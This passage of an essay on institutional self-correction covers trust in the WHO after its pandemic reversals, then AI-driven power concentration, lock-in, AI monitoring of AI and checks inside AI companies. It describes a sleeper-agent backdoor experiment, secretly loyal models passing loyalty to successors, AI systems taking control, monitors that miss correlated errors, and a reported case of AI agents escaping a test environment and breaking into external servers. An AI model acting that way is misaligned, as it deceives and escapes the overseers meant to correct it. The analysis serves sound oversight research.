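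Kluge, whose office withdrew the Italian report, won a second term as regional director in 2024 and is now Belgium's nominee. Sassmannshausen's profile, *Hans Kluge* (2026), presents him as a possible reformer from within. Whatever his merits, his career shows a gap in the panel's proposal. Even if every post were limited to a single term, a regional director who hoped to lead the whole organisation would still need votes from the governments that the regional office reports on.

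## What mistakes and corrections did to public trust

The WHO can only advise, so it has little influence over people who do not believe it. Its staff therefore risked losing influence by announcing that they had been wrong about masks or airborne transmission. Surveys show roughly how many people trusted the organisation during and after the pandemic, but it is much harder to tell how much of any change was due to its own mistakes and how much to politics.

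### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust in an institution is the belief that one can rely on what its staff say and do, and an institution is trustworthy if it deserves that belief. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC that it makes no sense to aim simply for more trust, because people who trust a swindler would be better off trusting less. She thinks people should trust those who are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

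A fall in trust may therefore correct excessive trust. Suppose an agency's firm statements prove right 80% of the time. Someone who expects them to be right 95% of the time trusts the agency too much, and will judge its statements better if that expectation falls to 80%. If a scandal lowers it to 40%, the same person will reject much sound advice. A poll would show a fall in trust in both cases.

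How much people should trust the WHO also depends on the subject. Learning in 2021 that the WHO had wrongly denied airborne transmission gave people good reason to doubt how it handles evidence from outside medicine, but little reason to doubt its advice on polio vaccines, which rests on decades of separate evidence. Most surveys measure trust in the WHO with one general question, so they cannot show whether people made this distinction.

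### About six in ten

*The effect of COVID-19 on public confidence in the World Health Organization* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2022) analyses interviews that the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of beliefs around the world, was conducting when the pandemic began. *Risk communication during COVID-19* (Varghese, Sabat and colleagues, 2021) studies seven European countries. *Demanding Results* (Kennish and Chennells, 2025) reports a survey of 34 countries for the Rockefeller Foundation, and the public relations company Edelman (2026) surveyed 16.

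| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 2017–2020 | 44,775 people in 40 countries | How much confidence they had in the WHO | 63% said "a great deal" or "quite a lot" |
| Varghese and colleagues | 2020 | Seven European countries | How far they trusted the WHO's information on COVID-19, from 1 to 5 | 60% chose 4 or 5 |
| Kennish and Chennells | August–September 2025 | 36,405 people in 34 countries | Whether they trusted the WHO | 60% |
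| Edelman | 2026 | 16 countries | Whether they trusted "global health authorities" to tell the truth about health | 61% chose one of the top four of nine points |

The similar results do not prove that trust stayed level, because the countries and questions differed, and Edelman did not name the WHO. The averages also hide large differences between countries. In 2020, 65% of Danes but 50% of French people trusted the WHO's information. Euronews (2025) reported a figure of 69% for Sweden and Norway in 2025.

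Only Guo and colleagues tried to measure a change in confidence in the WHO. Of the people interviewed before 2020, 59% had confidence in it, compared with 76% of those interviewed during 2020. The difference may not reflect a rise in confidence, because the World Values Survey normally covers each country once in a round, so the two groups mostly lived in different countries. About half of the later group lived in rural areas, compared with 30% of the earlier one.

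To get around this, Guo and colleagues compared countries that the pandemic hit hard with countries that it hit lightly. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in severity, measured by cases, multiplied the odds of having confidence in the WHO by 0.54. If 60% of people would otherwise have had confidence, about 45% would have it after such an increase. When they measured severity by deaths, the multiplier was 0.82, which would reduce 60% only to about 55%.

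Even the smaller estimate is doubtful. The researchers used each country's cases for the whole of 2020, so they treated someone interviewed in February as exposed to infections that happened that November. Their result is weak evidence that confidence fell in badly hit countries in the first year, and it doesn't cover later years.

For *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (2012), Bangerter, Krings and colleagues posted questionnaires to 2,400 Swiss people in the spring of 2009, at the start of the influenza pandemic, and again a year later. Among the 602 who replied both times, trust had fallen in almost every institution, particularly in the WHO. The pandemic proved milder than the WHO had feared, so an institution can probably lose trust by overestimating a danger as well as by underestimating one.

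### American opinion and party

The most complete polling series comes from the United States, where opinion of the WHO depends heavily on party. According to Pew Research Center's *4 facts about Americans' views of the World Health Organization*, 55% of 2,596 adults surveyed in February 2021 said the WHO had handled the pandemic well, and 42% said it had handled it badly. By comparison, 42% said their own country had handled it well.

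Pew also asked adults how much the United States benefits from belonging to the WHO. In April 2024, 25% of 3,600 respondents said a great deal, down eight percentage points from 2021, and about a third said a fair amount. Roughly 80% of Democrats said at least a fair amount, compared with 38% of Republicans.

The gap between the parties narrowed from 50 points in 2021 to 41 in 2024. Since the overall figure also fell, most of the fall must have been among Democrats. Pew conducted the 2021 survey a few weeks after President Joe Biden stopped Donald Trump's first attempt to leave the WHO, when many Democrats may have been defending the organisation against Trump. Some of the later decline may just have been that enthusiasm fading.

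In March 2025, after Trump had ordered a second withdrawal from the WHO, 32% of Americans approved of leaving and 52% disapproved (Pew Research Center, 2025). Approval was 58% among Republicans and 8% among Democrats (Pew Research Center, *Americans Give Early Trump Foreign Policy Actions Mixed or Negative Reviews*). Yet *Bipartisan Majorities Oppose US Disengaging from UN Agencies*, by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that majorities of both parties favoured membership. Pew had listed leaving among the new administration's policies, which probably encouraged people to answer as supporters or opponents of Trump. The Maryland programme asked about belonging to UN agencies, and it usually briefs people on the arguments first.

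People can approve of WHO membership without believing what the WHO says. In November 2025, Verasight's *Americans can't agree on which public-health source to trust most* reported that 18% of 1,000 adults had most confidence in international organisations such as the WHO, the largest share for any source of health information. The federal government had 15%, while 22% of adults had confidence in none of the sources.

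### Reversals, politics and rumours

Many Americans blame changes in official advice for their loss of trust. The de Beaumont Foundation, an American public health charity, ran polls and focus groups with the pollster Frank Luntz, and many participants still did not understand why recommendations had changed. SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues asked 4,208 adults in February 2022 why they trusted or distrusted public health agencies. Those with less trust mostly said that the recommendations were inconsistent and that politicians had influenced the advice. Few of those with high trust gave success in controlling the virus as their main reason.

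People are sometimes wrong about why they changed their minds, and studies of social media do not settle the question. *Evolving Face Mask Guidance During a Pandemic* compared American tweets before and after the CDC changed its advice on masks. The share of mask-related tweets that were negative rose by 0.5 percentage points after the agency recommended masks in April 2020, and by 3.4 points after it relaxed the advice in May 2021. *Trustworthiness Over Time on Twitter* found that some Twitter users in Norway took the health authorities' change of position on masks as a sign of dishonesty. Both studies cover only people who chose to tweet, and a change in advice also changes who tweets about it.

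Experiments deal with this problem by randomly assigning people to read different messages. In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five such experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections could raise support for science-based policies, but later news that the projections had changed could weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science. Emphasising the uncertainty also lowered trust in some contexts. Criticism of the science by Democratic politicians did more damage than criticism by Republicans, perhaps because people expected it less.

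Admitting uncertainty appears to reduce public trust only slightly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people on subjects such as migration and global warming. The small drop in trust in the figures and their source occurred mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range.

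Overconfident announcements seem to damage trust more than cautious ones when the evidence later changes. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) gave 328 British adults an invented government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine that either sounded certain or admitted uncertainty. Everyone then read information that conflicted with it. Trust in the government and willingness to be vaccinated fell more among those who had read the confident version. The WHO began its tweet denying airborne transmission with "FACT", which made its later change of position look worse than if it had hedged.

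People can also lose trust in an institution that has made no scientific mistake. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told some participants in an experiment that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Biden. Trump supporters who were told this trusted *Nature* much less, asked for fewer of its articles about vaccines and had less trust in scientists in general.

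The same effect may be shaping American opinion of the CDC on a much larger scale. SSRS found that 77% of adults trusted the agency's health recommendations in spring 2025, but only 50% did a year later. A reversal of pandemic advice in 2020 or 2021 cannot explain a 27-point fall over that year. In June 2025 the new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. People who trusted the agency less afterwards may have noticed a real change in how it reached its advice.

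American results are a poor guide to other countries. *Trust in scientific information mediates associations between conservatism and coronavirus responses* found a link between conservatism, distrust of scientific information and attitudes to the virus in the United States but in few other nations. There is also no sign of a general collapse of trust in science. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), a survey of 71,922 people, found that most people in most countries trust scientists. However, Pew Research Center reported that opinion of the United Nations as a whole had worsened in ten countries by 2026, and that its favourable rating in Nigeria fell from 80% to 63% in one year. If the WHO's rating fell in the same places, the decline might have had little to do with its advice on masks.

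False rumours also made some people less willing to be vaccinated, although this is not a direct measure of trust in the WHO. In September 2020 Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed about 6,000 people in Britain and the United States false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and 2,000 others accurate information. Among those who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the false claims reduced the share still saying so by about six percentage points in both countries.

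These studies show that reversals can reduce trust, especially after overconfident statements. In the United States, party loyalty and changes of political leadership seem to have mattered more. No study isolates the effect of the WHO's own corrections on trust in the WHO.

### What researchers and hospital staff criticised

*Examining criticism of WHO's COVID-19 response* (Mohamed Nour, Kisa and Kisa, 2025) is a scoping review, which sorts what researchers have written about a subject without judging who is right. The three screened over 2,000 studies and kept 11, all peer-reviewed, in English and published between 2021 and 2024 (*Why We Need to Talk About the Criticism of the WHO*). They sorted the criticisms into six themes: slow responses, poor communication, unequal access to vaccines, weak coordination between countries, dependence on donors, and a lack of trust and transparency. Several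 of these are complaints that the WHO had too little power or money.

The review is a useful list of complaints, but it cannot show how common or how justified each one was. It left out criticisms that appeared only in newspapers, in court cases or in Japanese. *Why the WHO failed when the world needed it most*, an opinion piece by the same authors in Science Norway, also goes further than its evidence when it says that Taiwan warned the WHO of human-to-human transmission and got no acknowledgement. Taiwan's email of 31 December 2019 asked for information about at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan and mentioned that the patients were in isolation. It did not mention transmission between people, although Taiwanese officials later argued that any health professional would have taken isolation as a hint of it.

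Hospital staff in a Polish survey were fairly positive about the WHO's December 2020 guidance on using protective equipment during shortages. *The COVID-19 Pandemic as a Lesson* (Lewicki, Bień-Kalinowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 542 respondents, 77% remembered the document and 68% said it had made them feel safer at work. Nurses were more likely to say so than doctors (72% compared with 55%), and 80% of all respondents wanted the WHO to adapt its recommendations more closely to local conditions.

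The survey did not measure trust in the WHO. The researchers invited 243 randomly chosen hospitals, but any employee could answer, so those who liked or remembered the guidance may have been more likely to reply. Respondents were also recalling their feelings almost five years later. That they felt safe is not evidence that they were, and some of the reassurance may have been misplaced because the WHO still treated airborne transmission as an exception when it issued the guidance.

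### Admitting a mistake or hiding it

According to Sandman, minutes of expert committees sometimes record members agreeing that their advice was wrong, then deciding to repeat it because they thought a reversal would reduce public trust in them and do more harm than the mistake. He adds that organisations often change their advice silently, as the WHO did on its website in 2021, or claim that the public misunderstood them. He does not accuse the WHO of deleting its old statements on airborne transmission.

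Officials might hide a mistake even when this harms their institution. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency would lose 5 points of public trust by admitting a mistake and 20 if outsiders exposed it. Hiding it then leads to a smaller expected loss only if the chance of exposure is below 25%. If outsiders have a 2% chance of finding out each month, the chance is 22% over one year and 70% over five. The expected loss from hiding the mistake is therefore 4.3 points over one year, slightly less than the 5 from admitting it, which gives an official who will change jobs in a year a reason to hide it. Over five years, the expected loss is 14 points. Meanwhile, people who never hear about the correction continue to follow the wrong advice.

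A written rule requiring officials to announce corrections could help, because they would not have to weigh the chance of exposure each time. The WHO nearly had such a rule. Jody Lanard's draft included a guideline on mistakes, but member states dropped it. The five guidelines they adopted cover building trust, announcing outbreaks early, being transparent, listening to the public and planning ahead. Sandman, the source of this account, does not give the governments' reasons. They may have feared that their own citizens would hold them to the same standard.

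Studies of scientists suggest that admitting an error often does less harm to a reputation than people fear. Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek (2016) asked 4,786 American adults to judge scientists whose findings other researchers had failed to reproduce. The scientists' reputations depended more on how they responded than on whether the original finding was true. Susan Feng Lu and colleagues (2013) studied retracted papers and found that citations to the author's earlier work fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with similar papers, with no such fall when the authors had reported the error themselves. Scientists who report their own errors may have been more careful from the start, so self-reporting may not explain the whole difference.

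In experiments by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) with more than 13,000 people in the United States and Denmark, openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing to take the vaccine. Koetke (2024) reported similar benefits when people saw scientists as intellectually humble, meaning willing to recognise the limits of what they know.

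But admitting a mistake does not reliably restore lost trust. Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Birte Englich (2020) told participants that many findings in psychology had failed to replicate, which lowered their trust in the field. Telling them about reforms, or even that later studies had replicated well, did not significantly restore it. In a Verasight poll, *Admitting past mistakes would build trust in public health*, the most popular answer to how public health could best regain trust was acknowledging past mistakes and learning from them, chosen by 35% of Americans. But people are not always good at predicting what would change their minds.

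An institution that wants to be trusted for decades is probably better off correcting its errors early and publicly. Doing so may lower public trust for a while, but the lower trust may be warranted. If a health agency successfully hides its errors, people will trust it more than it deserves and will be more likely to follow its next mistaken advice.

### The American withdrawal

Trump suspended American funding for the WHO in April 2020 and gave formal notice of withdrawal that July. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice. Biden cancelled the notice on his first day in office in January 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and the United States formally left on 22 January 2026.

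In a joint statement quoted by GZERO Media, the American health and state departments said that the WHO had "abandoned its core mission". They accused it of mishandling the pandemic, failing to reform and giving in to political influence from member states, notably China. Trump had also complained that the United States paid far more than China did. These charges had some truth, since the WHO had praised China in public while its officials complained in private, and it had been slow to correct its advice on masks and airborne transmission. But the administration also rejected the 2024 amendments to the IHR, although American officials under Biden had helped start the process that led to them.

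Kennedy defended the decision in a video to the World Health Assembly in May 2025, urging health ministers to treat it as a "wake-up call", California Insider reported. In Hirschman's terms, he hoped that exit would achieve what voice had not. There is a precedent at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, which the United States left at the end of 1984 and Britain left a year later. Both complained of bad management and political bias under its director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow. He failed to win a third term in 1987, and his successor made reforms. Britain returned in 1997 and the United States in 2003. The loss of money and members probably strengthened the critics who stayed, although some governments had wanted M'Bow to go anyway.

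The Soviet Union's departure from the WHO in 1949 had no such success, and it influenced the organisation more by returning with a proposal. It had complained that the WHO was doing too little for it, and several of its allies followed it out. They came back in the mid-1950s. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox, and the Assembly agreed the next year. The disease was gone by 1980.

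So far the American exit has not pushed the WHO towards the reforms that Trump's officials wanted. Losing its largest funder forced it to cut its budget and staff, but gave it hardly any reason to publish its corrections or protect whistleblowers. In May 2025 China promised it an extra $500 million over five years. If the WHO was too anxious to please China in 2020, depending more on Chinese money will not make it more willing to criticise China.

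A government that threatens to leave has more influence than one that has already left, because WHO officials can still act to keep it. The United States can still criticise the WHO, and its scientists can still publish evidence that contradicts the organisation's advice, but it no longer has a seat in the Assembly, where it could demand documents, propose rules and build a majority for them. Trump's order also recalled the American government staff who worked with the WHO and could have noticed mistakes from within. The United States will have no vote when governments elect Tedros's successor in May 2027.

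## How AI could remove the checks on those who control it

The United States could leave the WHO because membership is voluntary and Americans have other sources of medical advice. Citizens cannot leave a government so easily, but even dictators have always needed other people to fight, work and keep records for them. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could end this dependence. Whoever controlled the AI might then have little reason to listen to anyone, and few people could stop them.

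In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the think tank Forethought describes a future in which a small number of people make all the important decisions. They might use AI to seize control of governments and companies, become rich enough to bypass them, or confuse everybody else so thoroughly that nobody organises resistance. Hadshar worries most about combinations of these, because money buys political influence, political control makes it easier to get rich, and a confused public resists neither.

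### Company leaders, governments or the AI itself

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) names company leaders, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to seize power with AI. The chief executive of an AI company might have the most capable systems months before anyone outside the company. A head of state could insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, and might demand the same of AI in government offices.

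AI systems might also end up in control themselves, if their goals differed from what their developers intended. Somebody might seize a country with the help of AI systems that only appeared to be loyal, then lose it to them. Rule by AI systems would be worse for error correction than a human dictatorship, because a human dictator can at least have a change of heart.

Both accounts are forecasts. Forethought's report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and strategic planning, and that can control robots that could replace soldiers. Forethought judged the systems of April 2025 to be far short of this. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, she would expect only the kind of power concentration that has happened before. AI has improved quickly since April 2025, but no government has replaced its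 army or civil service with it.

### Staff who refuse or leak

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and ordered the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. But one officer's refusal is rarely enough to stop an order. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army jailed him, and other commanders carried out the order.

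The more people a plan needs, the more likely it is that one of them will refuse or expose it, even if each person independently has only a 1% chance of doing so.

| People the plan needs | Chance that nobody refuses or exposes it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

If AI did the work of 990 of the 1,000 people, the plan's chance of staying secret would rise from almost zero to 90%. This calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to refuse, but in reality they can encourage one another, and a secret police force can frighten them all at once. Still, large undertakings need many willing people. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million.

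Developers can also train AI to refuse illegal orders. However, a thousand copies of one model will tend to respond to an order in the same way, so they amount to one check instead of a thousand. If the training is good, every copy will refuse, but if somebody has trained the model to obey one person, no copy will. A well-trained model would be a stronger barrier than the consciences of the soldiers in any army.

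Forethought expects many people to press for AI that follows the law, but notes that "following the law" is hard to specify. In one of its scenarios, a government under threat of war hurriedly buys combat robots whose developers have trained them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The question would become urgent in a constitutional crisis, when judges and the president disagree about what is legal.

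A developer could also train a model to serve one person secretly. If a company's chief executive did this with the AI that builds the company's next models, each generation could pass the secret loyalty to the next, until it reached systems that an army had bought. In a simple demonstration of such hidden behaviour, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Nobody has shown that a company has done anything like this to a model on sale. Forethought argued in 2025 that it would be very hard to do without colleagues noticing, but is concerned that AI may replace those colleagues.

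Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from below 1% in February. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains that "led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it alone.

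To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over. Anthropic therefore relied on its own AI to judge how much work that AI was doing, and outsiders cannot tell whether the ratings are too high or too low. The figures also measure tasks, not jobs. Anthropic's engineers still supervise the work, and they can still tell others about it or refuse to do it.

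AI still falls short of skilled staff on some of this work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own employees' tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when people graded its work by hand. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. An employer that replaced its researchers with AI today would lose some quality as well as some potential critics, but the quality gap may not last long.

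### Rivals who could catch up

Competitors can expose each other's mistakes and give customers an alternative. The leading AI companies currently have models of similar ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests into one scale. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, scored 166, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a two-point lead was equivalent to about seven weeks of progress.

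One company could pull ahead if its AI sped up its research and its rivals' AI did not. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, say that its researchers attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself.

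When one AI company speeds up, how far its rivals fall behind depends on whether they speed up too. Suppose that company A is two months ahead of company B, and that A's pace of progress doubles. If B never speeds up, A will make 24 months of ordinary progress in a year while B makes 12, so the lead will grow to 14 months. If B's pace doubles three months after A's, the lead will stop growing at five months of ordinary progress, which B can cover in two and a half months at its new pace.

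A country with a permanent lead in AI could come to lead in everything else. No country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income. If a country with a quarter grew its income by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would have 99% of the total in about 25 years. Hadshar calls this "outgrowing the world" and thinks several complications make it less likely. Well before 25 years had passed, other countries would probably copy the technology or refuse to sell the leader materials it needed.

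Outsiders may not know how large a company's lead is, because companies use models internally for months before releasing them. Companies have recently begun to publish more. OpenAI released a history of its models' pretraining loss in November 2026, and Anthropic released its own on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its developers train it further for particular tasks, so it misses whatever the later training adds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that because researchers are still unsure how to make AI reliably pursue the right goals, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI developing its own successors.

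### A public that can tell what is happening

In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informants to watch 16 million people, or about one for every 60. Most governments could never have afforded surveillance on this scale. AI that reads messages, recognises faces and summarises conversations removes most of the cost. It also removes the informants, who might have warned their neighbours.

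Governments already use AI in this way. In *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after political unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. Some of the protesters' complaints may have been mistaken, but preventing protests also keeps officials from hearing the valid ones.

Persuasion could do similar damage without frightening anyone. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with AI models about political issues. The techniques that made the models most persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But the participants had agreed to these conversations, and outside an experiment people also hear from friends, newspapers and opposing campaigns. The study therefore shows that AI can change opinions, but not that a government could use it to control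 what a whole country believes.

Hadshar is more worried about a gradual loss of independent information. In her invented scenario, an American company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees all AI development. The company also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex AI's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict disaster. Citizens who ask their AI assistants, most of which come from the same two companies, hear persuasive arguments that the merger is in the national interest.

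AI systems trained by a company might favour its interests without anyone lying, simply because nobody checked for this bias. Citizens would be unable to detect it, just as a ministry that copied its plan from the WHO could not find the plan's errors. Hadshar says that this part of her argument has been studied least, and that people may be harder to manipulate than she fears.

### Lock-in

Researchers use the term lock-in for a state of affairs, such as a ruler's control or a set of values, that has become very hard to reverse. Death has limited every dictator's rule so far. China's economy grew much faster after Mao died, partly because his successors could abandon his policies. Hadshar argues that a government staffed by AI could keep pursuing a dead leader's goals indefinitely. Strikes and uprisings would have little effect if AI did the work and controlled the weapons. If one government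 ruled the whole world, there would be no foreign power to defeat it or show its citizens a better example.

Computer engineers use "error correction" to mean keeping data unchanged, and an AI that corrected errors in this sense would preserve its ruler's mistakes. Suppose a system stores its instructions in nine copies and regularly restores each part to whatever most copies contain. If each copy of a part independently has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, the chance that most of the nine are wrong is about one in 80 million. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman used this kind of reasoning to argue that AI could preserve detailed goals for millions of years. A dictator's AI could use the redundancy that Landau recommended to protect its instructions from every attempt to change them.

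Storing instructions reliably is much easier than running a country by them. The dictator's instructions might not cover problems that arise 200 years later, and the systems applying them could interpret them in conflicting ways. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists it among the systemic risks of AI, which arise from how people build AI into society and don't require anyone to intend harm.

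*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. Delegating decisions to AI does not by itself meet this definition, because people may keep the right to overrule the AI, the means to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anthropic's staff could take back the work that Claude led in August, but that might be much harder in ten years if the company had stopped hiring people who knew how to do it.

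Hadshar considers reasons why extremely concentrated power might still turn out tolerably. AI could make everybody rich, and a ruler with nothing to fear would have less reason to torture dissidents. She does not find these reasons very convincing, and Popper's argument about leaders whom nobody can remove gives a further reason for doubt, because a ruler who feels too secure to repress critics can also ignore them. Nobody has observed this kind of lock-in, and the case for it rests on several uncertain steps, but it is the one failure that later generations could not correct.

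### When AI checks AI

As AI does more of the work, people increasingly rely on AI to check it. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring software examined more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. Separate software checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People review the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000. If the software gives a serious case a low priority, employees may never read it.

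This arrangement works only if the checking software detects the working software's mistakes. In Epoch AI's November tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model reviewing its own work, or that of a closely related model, may therefore approve mistakes that a competent person would catch. Even models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

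If an AI reviewer misses 10% of dangerous flaws and a second reviewer's mistakes are independent, the two together miss 1%. If the second instead misses 60% of the flaws the first missed, they together miss 6%. Shared training similarly made the health agencies that doubted airborne transmission prone to the same mistakes. Most AI models learn from much the same text, and developers increasingly train new models on the output of older ones.

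Staff could read a random sample of the transcripts that the software had not flagged. Reading 50 would give them a 92% chance of finding a fault that affects one transcript in twenty, but only a 0.5% chance of finding one that affects one in 10,000. They could look for rarer faults by planting known errors and seeing whether the reviewers catch them. Some checks don't rely on a model's judgement. When mathematicians write a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, the checker accepts only valid steps, no matter who or what wrote them. Few decisions about safety come in a form that can be checked this way.

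### Checks inside the AI companies

OpenAI's directors tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not enforce their decision against the opposition of employees the company depended on. Here the employees' threat protected the chief executive, but if AI had been able to do their work, a similar threat would have had little effect, whichever side they took.

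In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. The company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

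Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. A company has good reasons to stop employees passing on secrets that could help hackers or competitors. But the researchers' colleagues now know that talking to an outside investigator can end in dismissal, and because they don't know exactly what is allowed, they will probably say less than they could. The three researchers could still publish their side immediately, which was harder for Zambon while he worked for the WHO.

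OpenAI had also reorganised its internal safety work. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that senior staff in separate teams had taken over the team's duties. Different people were now responsible for biological and cyber risks, it said, so no single team assessed them all. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). In early August, after the reported change, the company slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a critical threshold. At least one internal check was still working, although a danger that combines biology and hacking might now be easier to miss.

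Anthropic has a different structure, which Fortune described in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly own the company's stock. On almost everything else, a single share controlled by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, so the other shareholders together could not outvote them. The founders lose this control if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share.

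The arrangement makes it harder for investors to push for a dangerous but profitable product, but it also means investors who thought the founders were being reckless could do little except sell. The trustees are therefore the main people inside the structure who could act against the founders, by choosing directors willing to do so. Their power has no end date, but it can be amended, because shareholders' documents can change. Nobody will know how independent the trustees are until they disagree with the founders about something important.

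Outside evaluators are another check. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In METR's November assessment, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of important evidence that readers could not see.

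Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a method for building AI faster would defeat the purpose of assessing how fast AI is improving. But readers then have to take METR's word for its conclusions, and other researchers cannot look for its mistakes. METR also depends on the cooperation of AI companies. Chan and Huamani report that it takes donations and refuses payment for evaluations, but that the companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic invited METR, whereas banks have no say in whether examiners visit. A regulator with access to the full evidence would be a stronger check, even if the public saw no more than it does now.

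California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously. The protection does not cover reports to journalists or private evaluators such as METR. It may also not cover an employee who notices safety practices slowly eroding but cannot point to a specific danger, although other employment laws could still apply.

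### Could AI make correction easier?

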